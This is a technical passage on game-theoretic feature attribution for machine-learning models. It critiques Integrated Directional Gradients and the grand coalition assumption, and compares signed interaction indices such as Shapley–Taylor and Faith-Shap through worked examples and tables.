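The residual is most useful as a warning when the Shapley value is close to zero. In a hypothetical admissions system, the decision depends on the combination of gender and department, and the worths are the same as in XOR. Both features have a Shapley value of zero, which hides the effect of gender, but their residuals are not zero. In the office example, light has a Shapley value of −0.04 because its contributions of +0.16 and −0.24 almost cancel. Its residual distinguishes it from a feature that makes no difference.

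Residuals also show which features interact. For the model x1 + 2x2x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero, all three Shapley values are 1. Feature 1 has a residual of zero because adding it to any coalition changes the value by the same amount. Features 2 and 3 have non-zero residuals, but Kumar and colleagues show that these cancel when added together, which means the two features interact only with each other.

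The method needs the worth of every coalition, which limits it in practice to 20 or 30 features, far fewer than the 400 patches in the image tests. Kumar and colleagues present residuals as a warning to attach to Shapley values, not as a measure of importance. They had not tested whether people make better decisions with residuals, and caution that users may find them as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

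## What supports the claim that dropping the assumption gives non-intuitive results?

API, MCI and Shapley residuals keep the game and change what the analyst computes from it. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, instead build a game in which the grand coalition assumption always holds. They claim that formulations without the assumption give non-intuitive results for feature interactions. They argue for this but report no experiment with such a formulation, so the support for the claim is their reasoning and, less directly, their own method's performance.

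### The claim and its reasons

Sikdar and colleagues study text classifiers, where single words can be a poor guide to meaning. In the film review "Frenetic but not really funny", for example, "funny" counts against the film. They therefore want a score v(S) for the importance of any meaningful group of features S, and they treat v as a characteristic function. They call v well-behaved if it is non-negative, zero on the empty set, monotone and superadditive. They argue that if features cooperate, a group should never matter less after more features join it.

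One reason given is that players can always do nothing, so a newcomer who would only lower a coalition's earnings can stay inactive and leave them unchanged. Words don't have this option, because the classifier reads "not" whenever it is in the sentence. Even for people, the argument doesn't establish superadditivity. It shows that two merged groups earn at least as much as the better of the two, but superadditivity requires at least their sum. Under OR, for example, two groups that each earn 1 still earn only 1 when merged, which meets the first requirement but not superadditivity.

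Sikdar and colleagues also hold that importance has no direction, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class matters as much as one that counts equally strongly for it. This usage is reasonable, and it justifies non-negative scores but not monotone ones. In XOR, the size of the change in output is never negative, yet it falls from 1 to 0 when the second feature is added to the first.

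Ballestero Ribó's (2025) master's thesis on the method, *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, offers a way to fill this gap by interpreting importance as the amount of information in the features that the model effectively uses. If adding a feature never removes information, such a score is monotone. But two copies of a feature carry no more information than one, so the score still wouldn't be superadditive.

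Their remaining reason is that games without the assumption are hard to interpret. This has some merit, since the Shapley values of zero in XOR hide two strong effects. But games that satisfy the assumption can be just as hard to interpret. When a model multiplies 0.1 by 60, the game is convex, yet the user learns little about the two numbers from their equal shares of 3. To support the claim, someone would have to explain the same predictions with and without the assumption and ask people which results they find more intuitive.

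### How Integrated Directional Gradients works

The method, Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), starts from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, and finally words. Only groups in this tree get a score, so two words from opposite ends of a sentence don't form a group of their own. Sikdar and colleagues explain alongside their published code that the groups continue below the level of words. The model splits words into tokens and represents each token by 768 numbers, called its embedding. These numbers are the features, and each one is also a group. M contains all the groups, from single numbers up to the whole text.

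Let x be the embedded text, b a baseline of zeros, and f the model's output for the class it predicts. For a group S, let z_S be the vector that equals x − b on the features in S and zero elsewhere. Dividing z_S by its length ‖z_S‖ gives a direction, and the gradient of f shows how fast the output changes in that direction. IDG averages this rate of change along the straight line from b to x:

IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + α(x − b)) · (z_S / ‖z_S‖) dα.

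The averaging comes from Integrated Gradients, the single-feature method that Chang and colleagues used as a comparison. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) explains that the averaging is meant to address saturation, which can make the gradient at the input close to zero even if the feature matters.

IDG then drops the sign and divides by the total over all groups, which gives the dividend of S:

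d(S) = |IDG(S)| / Σ |IDG(T)|, where the sum runs over all groups T in M.

The importance of S is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it, including S itself:

v(S) = Σ d(T), where the sum runs over the groups T in M that are contained in S.

In most attribution games, the analyst measures each coalition's worth and subtracts to get the dividends. IDG instead defines the dividends first and adds them up to get the worths. It never runs the model on part of the text with the rest blanked out. The paper's diagrams show the lost sign as a colour, with green for groups that support the predicted class and magenta for groups that oppose it.

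### The axioms and the comparison with other methods

Sikdar and colleagues propose eight axioms. Four are the conditions for a well-behaved v, with v(∅) = 0 under the name "normality". The other four adapt axioms for single features:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature that never affects the output adds nothing to the score of any group.
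- Symmetry preservation: two features with equal values and the same role in the model and the tree add the same amount to a group.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores.

The paper compares IDG with earlier methods for scoring groups of features. LS-Tree, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index and Archipelago draw on cooperative game theory, while SCD/SOC and HEDGE do not start from axioms. The table summarizes the comparison.

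| Property | SCD/SOC and HEDGE | LS-Tree, Shapley–Taylor, Archipelago | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved characteristic function | not applicable | no | yes |
| Non-negativity, normality, monotonicity, superadditivity | no | no | yes |
| Model evaluated only on realistic inputs | no | no | yes |
| Sensitivity, symmetry preservation, completeness, implementation invariance | no | yes | yes |
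| Linearity | no | yes | no |

In six rows of the original table, only IDG has a tick. One of these rows is for the grand coalition assumption as a whole, and four are for its individual parts. These five rows show that the other methods lack the assumption, but not that lacking it does any harm.

IDG's tick in the remaining row, which concerns realistic inputs, is doubtful. Sikdar and colleagues object that the other methods replace absent words with a blank token, producing texts that nobody trained or tested the model on. But IDG takes its gradients at points between a baseline of zeros and the real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, note that these don't represent text either, because words occupy separate points in the embedding space with nothing meaningful in between.

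Completeness is also less informative for IDG than for the Shapley value, because IDG's total is always 1, whether the text changed the probability by 0.9 or by 0.001. Sikdar and colleagues acknowledge that this satisfies completeness trivially. Normalising the scores makes them lose linearity, which the researchers accept because normalised scores "provided much more intuitive results" during design. They give no figures to support this judgment, which concerns normalisation, not the grand coalition assumption.

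### The evaluation

Sikdar and colleagues trained XLNet (base and large) and BERT to classify reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), Yelp and IMDB as positive or negative. Accuracy was between about 92% and 98%, except for BERT on SST, where it was 77%.

They then searched the test reviews for negations such as "never" and "lacks". SST labels the sentiment of every phrase, so they could look for a negation followed by a phrase with a clear sentiment. For Yelp and IMDB, they picked 100 examples from each by hand. In one of the few cases the paper diagrams, a customer writes "Nice atmosphere. Cheeseburger was not all that." BERT correctly classifies the review as negative. IDG marks the first sentence as opposing that prediction and the whole review as supporting it. Sikdar and colleagues conclude that IDG captures the interaction between the two sentences.

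The paper includes no quantitative comparison with another method because, in its account, the available tests are flawed. A common test removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the model's performance drops, but this again runs the model on texts unlike its training data. Another test adds noise to the model's weights or retrains it. The explanations may then differ because the models differ, so the test can't show whether the model or the method is responsible. Asking people to judge explanations has similar problems, according to the paper.

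These difficulties are real, and the image tests of API ran into the first one. But Sikdar and colleagues also repeat a warning from the original Integrated Gradients paper that an explanation may look non-intuitive because of the data, the model or the explanation method. The same warning applies to their own claim. If a game without the grand coalition assumption gives "not really funny" a strange score, the classifier may have learned something strange, and the score may correctly reflect it.

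### Good behaviour by construction

The checks in this part and the next are original calculations and do not appear in the paper.

IDG satisfies the four axioms because it computes each dividend from an absolute value, which is never negative. Scores built from nonnegative dividends must be monotone and superadditive, whatever the model does. An analyst could even ignore the model, roll a die to choose each group's dividend, and divide by the total, and the scores would still satisfy all four axioms.

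For the model 2x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), feature 1 alone raises the output to 2, and adding feature 2 lowers it to 1. IDG scores feature 1 at 0.54, feature 2 at 0.27 and the pair at 1. Adding feature 2 therefore raises the coalition's importance while lowering the output. This is consistent if importance has no direction, but then the rising scores are not evidence that the features cooperate in the model.

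An example from the paper's appendix shows how this affects a reader. A critic writes that Ganesh "is successful in a midlevel sort of way" but that nothing about his career is worth two hours of attention. The classifier wrongly labels the review positive, with probability 0.56. IDG assigns 0.176 of the importance to the favourable opening and 0.824 to the unfavourable rest. Sikdar and colleagues suggest that the model's low confidence may explain the error, and call for further investigation. The scores alone don't explain the error, because most of the importance goes to the part that contradicts the prediction.

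Dropping the sign has an advantage when there are two classes. The gradients for one class are those for the other with their signs reversed, so their absolute values are identical. IDG therefore gives the same scores whichever class the analyst explains, and only the colours swap. API lacks this property. Ordinary prediction games can't be superadditive for both classes unless they are additive, but this restriction doesn't apply to IDG because its v(S) doesn't measure the model's output when only S is present.

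### What a group score contains

Integrated Gradients gives each feature i the score

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i dα,

where the integral averages the feature's gradient along the same straight line that IDG uses. Multiplying out the dot product in the definition of IDG(S) gives one term for each feature in S: its gradient times x_i − b_i, divided by ‖z_S‖. The length ‖z_S‖ is the same at every point on the line, so averaging the terms gives

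IDG(S) = (Σ IG_i) / ‖z_S‖, where the sum runs over the features in S.

A group's score is therefore the sum of its members' single-feature scores, divided by the distance between the input and the baseline on those features. Someone who knows the single-feature scores and the distances can calculate every group score without running the model again, so the published algorithm computes the gradients once for each point on the line and derives all the group scores from them.

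The scores for individual words can reflect interactions, since the gradient for "funny" may depend on whether "not" is present. But grouping the two words adds no further information about how they interact. The table shows the result for small models at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). AND, OR and XOR are written as formulas that also accept values between 0 and 1, because IDG needs gradients.

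| Model | Interaction I_12(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 1 |
| AND: x₁x₂ | +1 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 1 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | −1 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 1 |
| x₁ alone | 0 | 0.586 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | −2 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

For x₁ + x₂, each feature has an IG score of 1. The single features are at distance 1 from the baseline and the pair is at distance √2, so the IDG values are 1, 1 and 2/√2 = 1.414. Dividing by their total of 3.414 gives dividends of 0.293, 0.293 and 0.414. For AND and OR, each feature has an IG score of ½, so the IDG values are half as large, and dividing by their total gives the same dividends.

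IDG can't distinguish features that complement each other from features that duplicate each other or don't interact at all. In all three cases, the pair scores 0.414 more than its members separately, which looks like synergy but is due to the √2. In XOR, both IG scores are zero, so all the dividends are zero divided by zero.

Second derivatives can tell these models apart. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) proposes Integrated Hessians for this purpose. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the method as applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores. The pair's score is 0 in the sum, +0.25 in AND and −0.25 in OR. In a sentiment classifier, the method found a large positive interaction between the two words in "painfully funny".

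The scores for the model that uses only x₁ conflict with the paper's Sensitivity (b) axiom. Feature 2 never affects the output, so under this axiom it should add nothing to any group's score. But adding it to feature 1 raises the score from 0.586 to 1. The published proof relies on the directional derivative being the same with and without the ignored feature, but including that feature lengthens z_S from 1 to √2, which changes the derivative.

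The axiom would still fail without the division by length. The pair would then have the same dividend as feature 1, and since v({1,2}) includes both dividends, the score would rise from 0.5 to 1. Ballestero Ribó restates the axiom and repeats the proof.

The pair's own dividend is large in these small models, where it reflects only distances, but almost disappears in real texts. In the diagram for "Frenetic but not really funny", two words score 0.269 and 0.137, which add up to 0.406, and the phrase they form scores 0.407. The phrase's own dividend is therefore about 0.001, which could be a rounding error. All the word scores in the sentence add up to 0.997 out of 1.

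A longer IMDB review in the appendix shows the same pattern.

| Sentence | Sum of word scores | Score of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Apart from Helena Bonham Carter, there is nothing worthy about this movie. | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| And the surprise ending?! | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| The thought of a sequel is even more annoying. | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Save your money, wait for the video and ignore that too. | 0.363 | 0.364 |

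The sentence scores also add up to exactly 1, the score of the whole review. Sikdar and colleagues chose these reviews for their negations, but joining "nothing" to "worthy" has no visible effect on the importance scores.

This happens because there are so many features. If each word is one token, a two-word phrase contains 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, each with its own dividend. Suppose their average gradients all have the same size g. Before normalisation, their dividends add up to 1,536g. The phrase's dividend is at most √1,536 × g, or about 39g, which is less than 3% of that total. It reaches this maximum only if all the numbers change by the same amount and push the output in the same direction. A word's score is therefore little more than the total size of its gradients.

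When Sikdar and colleagues discuss negation, they point to the colours, which show the sign of IDG(S). That sign is the sign of the summed IG scores, so adding up the ordinary Integrated Gradients scores for the cheeseburger review would give the same colours. IG scores for a whole text sum to f(x) − f(b), so the complete review is green whenever the model's output for the predicted class is higher for the review than for the baseline. This holds whether or not the model has combined the two sentences in any interesting way.

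### Later uses of the method

Other researchers have since applied and adapted IDG. Heese, one of its three creators, also extended it to image classifiers in a 2021 bachelor's thesis, *Applying an Axiomatic Model Attribution Technique to Deep-Learning Image Modeling*, which uses image segments as the groups.

Ballestero Ribó's thesis includes the kind of numbers that the original paper leaves out. He trained a BERT classifier to detect hate speech in social media posts and compared IDG with Integrated Gradients and SHAP. In the dataset, HateXplain, human annotators had marked the words that made them judge a post hateful, and he measured how well each method's word scores matched these marks. He also tested how much the model's confidence fell when he removed the highest-scoring words, and how much of it remained when he kept only those words. Higher values are better in every row.

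| Measure | IDG | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the annotators' marks | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Confidence lost when top words are removed | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Confidence kept when only top words remain | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

If "intuitive" means agreement with people, the first row is the closest thing to experimental support for Sikdar and colleagues' claim. The support is weak because the claim is about interactions, and scores for single words don't show what happens when words combine. IDG also differs from SHAP in much more than the grand coalition assumption, so the assumption may not explain why IDG agrees better with people. In the other two rows, which measure how well the scores reflect the model, SHAP does best without any guarantee of monotonicity or superadditivity.

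Ballestero Ribó also tested the phrase scores by removing or keeping whole phrases, and obtained 0.13 and 0.72 on the same two measures. He had no other method's phrase scores to compare them with. He warns that IDG artificially inflates the scores of longer phrases, so he gives them less weight in his average. Some of this inflation is unavoidable under the assumption, because a monotone score can never rank a phrase below any of its parts.

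The most elaborate successor is *H-Sets*, an image method by Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026). It first searches for groups of interacting pixels, then scores each group with an adapted form of IDG. The search uses second derivatives, which they say can find interacting groups that purely gradient-based methods miss. This fits the derivation above, in which IDG's group values depend only on single-feature scores and distances. But the search accepts a pair only if its second derivative is above a positive threshold, so it would skip the two features of OR.

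Mehrotra and colleagues keep the absolute value in the scoring and say they do so to make the game fit the conditions. They take it at each point on the line instead of after averaging, so opposite gradients no longer cancel as they do for XOR. In a one-sentence proof, they infer the four conditions from the positivity of the game. However, the pseudo-code in their appendix omits the absolute value, and without it the scores are not guaranteed to be positive.

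The scores are also claimed to be linear, which conflicts with non-negativity. Under linearity, reversing the sign of a model's output would reverse the sign of every score, but a non-negative score can't become negative.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared H-Sets with other methods by replacing the pixels each method scored highest and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. H-Sets did best for all four networks on both image collections, though sometimes by only 0.01 or 0.02. Part of the advantage comes from starting the search at pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highly. With random starting pixels, H-Sets' score for the ResNet classifier on ImageNet dropped from 0.26 to 0.17, below the 0.23 of Integrated Gradients alone. The tests compare complete methods and include no version of H-Sets that keeps the signs, so they can't show whether the grand coalition assumption contributed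 to the result.

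## Are negative interactions a defect or information?

Integrated Directional Gradients has no negative scores, and Aggregated Positive Interactions replaces negative interactions with zero. Other methods keep negative values, which can indicate that one word in a sentence reverses the meaning of another.

### A word that reverses another

An invented classifier scores phrases for positive sentiment. It gives "not" a score of −0.5, "good" a score of 2 and "not good" a score of −1.5. The interaction between the two words is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −3. The word "good" raises the score by 2 on its own but lowers it by 1 after "not".

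Adding half the interaction to each word's solo worth gives Shapley values of −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", which add up to −1.5, the worth of the two words together. But two unrelated words with fixed effects of −2 and 0.5 would get the same Shapley values, so the values alone don't show that "not" has reversed the effect of "good".

A non-negative, monotone function can't represent it either. If "good" scores 2, "not good" must score at least 2, but the classifier's output falls to −1.5. Using absolute values doesn't help, because adding "not" to "good" still lowers the score from 2 to 1.5. If the function must also be superadditive, "not good" must score at least 2.5, the sum of 0.5 for "not" and 2 for "good". Scores of 0.5, 2 and 3 for "not", "good" and "not good" would satisfy every condition, but they would fit "very good" equally well.

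To tell "good" and "not good" apart, the analyst has to add a separate sign, as Integrated Directional Gradients does with its colours. The sign shows that the two phrases point in opposite directions, but the size is still wrong, at 2.5 or more instead of 1.5.

### How the signed scores work

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages a pair's interaction over all coalitions T of the other players:

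Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × I_ij(T).

Each possible size of T gets the same total weight. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, define the same quantity by merging i and j into one player. The index is the merged player's Shapley value minus the Shapley values of i and j, each computed with the other missing. In OR, the merged player is worth 1 and so is each feature without the other, so the index is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In XOR, the merged player is worth 0, so the index is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

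This index doesn't satisfy efficiency, because the Shapley values reported beside it already add up to v(N). In OR, ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, although the pair is worth 1. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed, does add up. If the analyst stops at pairs, each single feature gets its solo worth, and each pair gets

Σ_T [ 2 |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × I_ij(T).

Each feature then scores 1 in both OR and XOR, and the pair scores −1 in OR and −2 in XOR. A negative pair score corrects for the two features being worth less together than the sum of their solo worths.

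Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use a regression instead. They choose scores for features and pairs so that the scores inside each coalition add up as closely as possible to its worth. The fit must be exact for the empty coalition and the grand coalition. The resulting pair score is

Σ_T [ 6 (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × I_ij(T).

With two features, the fit is exact for every coalition and gives the same scores as Shapley–Taylor. With more features, the three indices average the same interactions with different weights. With four features, for example, a pair can be joined by zero, one or two others. The Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally, at 1/3 each, while Shapley–Taylor weights them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and Faith-Shap weights them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

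*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a method that separates finding an interaction from scoring it. A group's score is its worth v(S). Fumagalli and colleagues call this kind of quantity a joint effect, as opposed to an interaction effect. A negative score means the group lowers the output, whether or not its members interact. The pair scores 1 in OR and 0 in XOR.

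To find the groups, Archipelago measures each pair's interaction with all other features absent and again with all of them present, then averages the squares of the two values. Squaring discards the sign but prevents positive and negative interactions from cancelling. In the three-player majority vote, a pair's interactions cancel in the Shapley interaction index, but Archipelago's detector returns 1.

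*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) uses a sentence's parse tree to score each word. It chooses the scores whose sums best match, by least squares, the model's outputs across all nodes of the tree. A negative score means that the word lowers the output in this fit. In a two-word phrase, each word's score is its solo worth plus a third of the interaction, and the remaining third is the error at the top of the tree. The words therefore score 2/3 each in OR and 1/3 each in XOR. To measure interactions, *LS-Tree* uses Cook's distance, a statistic for how far a fit would move if one data point were removed. Its standard form is built from squares, so it gives the size of an interaction but not its direction.

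| Score for the pair | OR | XOR | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Archipelago, detection | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Archipelago, group score | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| LS-Tree, error at the top of the tree | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

### Redundancy, saturation and reversal

A negative interaction can arise in at least three ways. Two features may substitute for each other (redundancy), the output may be close to its ceiling (saturation), or one feature may change the direction of the other's effect (reversal). The saturation example in the table uses the earlier pair of features that each add 2 to the log-odds, here starting from log-odds of 0, with worths on the probability scale.

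| Cause | Example | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Interaction | What feature 2 adds to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Saturation | Log-odds | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 | 0.10 |
| Reversal | "not good" | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | −1 |

The last column separates the examples. After feature 1, feature 2 adds nothing in OR, a smaller amount of the same sign under saturation, and an amount of the opposite sign under reversal. Partial redundancy can look just like saturation, so it helps to repeat the calculation on another scale. The interaction in the saturation example disappears on the log-odds scale. No increasing change of scale can remove the other two interactions, because a feature that adds nothing after feature 1 on one scale also adds nothing on the new scale, and a feature that raises the output alone but lowers it when feature 1 is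 present still does so.

Reversal also violates monotonicity, which the other two causes can leave intact, as they do in OR and the log-odds example. Under reversal, the same feature raises the output when added to one coalition and lowers it when added to another, so the game is not monotone whichever class the analyst explains.

A reader cannot infer the cause of an interaction from its sign alone, because the sign also depends on whether the features raise or lower the model's output. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 2 and together lower it by 3. The words overlap, yet their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1. Tsang and colleagues use this pair to criticise the Shapley–Taylor index, which gives it a positive score although both words are negative. The score correctly measures interaction, but a reader could mistake it for sentiment. Reporting each word's solo worth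 beside the interaction would prevent that.

Of the three causes, reversal should surprise users least, at least in text, since anyone who reads "not good" expects "not" to cancel the praise. Redundancy is easy to accept if the user knows that the two features overlap. Otherwise, a minus sign between two features that both favour approving a loan looks like a conflict. Saturation is the hardest to make sense of, because the minus sign comes from the scale and the features may be unrelated. This ranking is a judgement, not the result of a user study. If the ranking is right, the claim by Sikdar and colleagues is more plausible for saturation than for negation, the example they chose to illustrate their method.

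### Experiments with known interactions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether signed interactions can recover the structure of a formula. They generated three sets of 10,000 formulas with binary variables: one with addition and multiplication, one with AND and OR, and one with exponents. Variables joined by AND or multiplication have positive interactions and belong in the same group, while variables joined by OR have negative interactions and belong in different groups. For each method, the table shows the share of operations whose variables it grouped correctly.

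| Method | Addition and multiplication | AND and OR | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grouping | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Scores based on erasing inputs | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| Pairwise Shapley interactions | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

This directly tests the sign of the interaction, because the pairwise method merges variables only if their interaction is positive. The pairwise method did almost as well as the new method. The erasure scores were close to chance on AND and OR, possibly because erasing one branch of an OR changes nothing if another branch is still true. However, a trained network may not have the exact, known structure of these formulas.

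More recently, Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije tested larger groups of features in *Unlocking the Game* (2025). Their method, GEM-FIX, estimates a game's Harsanyi dividends from a sample of coalitions. The number of dividends grows exponentially with the number of features, but GEM-FIX needs only one unknown per sampled coalition. They created 120 datasets, each with an outcome that combined single-feature effects with six planted interactions, two each among pairs, triples and groups of four, and counted the interactions that GEM-FIX reported above a threshold of 0.001.

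| Size of group | Planted | Found | Missed | Falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 236 | 4 | 43 |
| 3 | 240 | 228 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 19 |

GEM-FIX found 98% of the pairs but only 67% of the groups of four. Many errors came from overlapping terms. If a dataset contained interactions among {1,2} and {1,2,3}, for example, the method might also report {1,3} and {2,3}. These figures don't show whether GEM-FIX got the signs right. Read literally, the published pseudo-code adds up absolute values when it assembles the interactions, which would discard their signs.

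Another way to test signed scores is to rebuild the game from them. In OR, the scores 1, 1 and −1 reproduce the worth of every coalition, but without the −1, the pair would be worth 2 instead of 1. The negative score is therefore part of an accurate description of the game, however a user interprets it.

In *shapiq* (2024), Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues ran such a test with their Python library of the same name. For each coalition, they added up the scores of all groups inside it and compared the sum with its actual worth. They measured the match by R², which is 1 if the sums are exact and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average worth.

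Shapley values alone often failed this test. In artificial games with a single interaction, R² was 0.11 when four players interacted and −0.57 when eight did. For explanations of single predictions, R² was 0.66 with an image classifier and 0.36 with a model of Californian house prices. For explanations of the house-price model's overall performance, it was −1.62, far worse than guessing the average.

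Adding pair scores improved the match considerably. Faith-Shap's match also improved each time the analysis included larger groups, which its regression is designed to achieve. Shapley–Taylor and an efficient variant of the Shapley interaction index, which Muschalik and colleagues recommend as a default, didn't always improve. The results don't separate positive from negative interactions, so they support reporting interactions in general. The case for keeping the sign rests on arithmetic like that for OR.

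Evidence from real text is weaker, because nobody knows the true interactions inside a language model. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a BERT classifier that reads the first two sentences of a film review and is right 82% of the time. In "I have never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" both have negative scores, but their interaction is +0.818. In a review that calls something "the only good element" of a poor film, "only" and "good" both have positive scores, but their interaction is −0.375. Both results agree with how people read the sentences. But Tsai and colleagues chose the two examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often the method gives sensible results.

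### When the indices disagree

Two indices can give the same pair opposite signs, which is the main difficulty with signed scores. Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with a task for up to 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing. In a larger team, each person adds 1 to the total and each pair subtracts 0.1, because two people may fail to cooperate. The Shapley interaction index for a pair is 0, Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1 and Faith-Shap gives −0.09.

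The indices disagree because the interaction depends on who else is present. When no one else is present, two people achieve 1.9 together, so their interaction is +1.9. When one other person is already there, it is −1.1, because either newcomer would be enough to get the task going. With two or more others, only the penalty of −0.1 remains. The table shows the weight each index gives these cases, calculated from the formulas above and rounded.

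| Others present | Interaction | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.9 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| One | −1.1 | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| Two or more | −0.1 | 80% | 65% | 87% |
| **Weighted average** | | **0** | **+0.10** | **−0.09** |

Tsai and colleagues consider −0.1 the natural answer because the team has diminishing returns. That answer is right for someone deciding whether to enlarge a team that already works, but the positive sign is more useful to someone bringing the first two people together.

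If each pair lowers the total by 0.2 instead, all 11 people together achieve nothing. Every Shapley–Taylor score for a person or a pair is then zero, although any team of two to ten people achieves something. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.19 and each person 0.95, which describes those teams much better.

The second game has increasing returns, and the signs are reversed. Each member of a family can manage a wind turbine, and the building cost per turbine falls as more members join. The family already owns one turbine, so a single member has nothing to build. The first two members therefore interact strongly negatively, while members of larger groups interact positively. Faith-Shap gives +0.07, the Shapley interaction index −0.12 and Shapley–Taylor −0.29. The sign of an index therefore means little unless the analyst also states which coalitions the index weights most heavily.

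### When there are too many scores

Signs are harder to interpret in groups of three or more features. Muschalik and colleagues use the usual reading, synergy for positive and redundancy for negative, for groups of any size, whereas Pelegrina and colleagues consider the meaning clear only for pairs. If any one of three features is enough for an output of 1 and the others add nothing, each feature has a dividend of +1, each pair has −1, and the group of three has +1. The group's +1 corrects for the three pairs, which together subtract too much, so it doesn't reflect synergy.

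The number of scores is also a problem for a user who has to read them. A review of 15 words has 105 pairs and 455 triples. Estimating the scores is often feasible. In tests by Tsai and colleagues on 15-word reviews, Faith-Shap reached a fixed level of accuracy after about 890 runs of the model, compared with 2,780 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Part of the difference comes from the estimation methods, since only Faith-Shap used regression.

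Adding up all the interactions inside a group gives a shorter explanation, but positive and negative ones can cancel. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by dividing the group into subgroups in two ways, one that maximizes the subgroups' total Shapley value and one that minimizes it. The difference between the two totals measures how strongly the members interact, though not in which direction.

Other researchers show fewer groups. Mehrotra and colleagues limited both H-Sets and Archipelago to five groups per image when comparing them. Muschalik and colleagues warn that displaying many interactions may overload users and lead them to misread the model, and suggest that wider use may require tests with people.

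## What would an attribution look like if the grand coalition did not form?

If players would rather not form the grand coalition, game theorists can divide an amount other than v(N), or divide v(N) in a way that accounts for the players' groups. An analyst can apply either approach to features, but the scores then often don't add up to any model output.

### Dividing what each group earns

Aumann and Drèze assume that the players have already split into separate groups and that no money passes between groups. Their rule keeps three of Shapley's requirements: symmetry (within each group), dummy, and additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. It replaces efficiency with relative efficiency, which requires the shares in each group to add up to that group's worth. They prove that the only rule that meets all four requirements is to compute the Shapley value within each group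 as if the other players did not exist.

If farmers 1 and 2 form a coalition and farmer 3 stays alone, the rule gives each farmer 5. In XOR, if the two features are in separate coalitions, the rule gives each feature 1, although the model outputs 0 when both are present. Each score correctly describes the model's output with only that feature present, but the user asked about the prediction with both.

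When every feature forms its own group, each feature's Aumann–Drèze value is its solo worth. This score can be useful, as it did well in the test on breast cancer genes, but it leaves out every effect of combining features. In AND, for example, both features get 0 even though the output is 1.

The rule also ignores what players could earn outside their group. If the left glove's owner pairs up with the owner of one right glove, they get ½ each, even though the left glove's owner could have traded with the other right glove's owner instead. The other solutions that Aumann and Drèze study, such as the core, account for these outside opportunities. The omission matters less for features than for people, because features have no such opportunities to bargain with.

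### Dividing the best available total

Someone still has to choose the groups. In *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019) imagine a planner who picks the most productive arrangement and then shares out its total. Cohesive efficiency requires the shares to add up to the largest total that the players can earn by splitting into groups. That total is the worth of N in the superadditive cover, which was 15 for the three farmers.

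The table applies both rules to the three small models.

| Model | Output | Shapley value | Aumann–Drèze, features apart | Shapley value of the cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In OR and XOR, the cover's shares add up to 2, an output that neither model ever produces.

The scores in the last column match those of Aggregated Positive Interactions (API). With two features, both rules add half the interaction to each solo worth if the interaction is positive and ignore it otherwise. With three features, the rules can differ. In the game where each pair is worth 1 and all three players together are worth 1.8, splitting up gains nothing, so the cover leaves each player's Shapley value at 0.6, while API gives each player ⅔.

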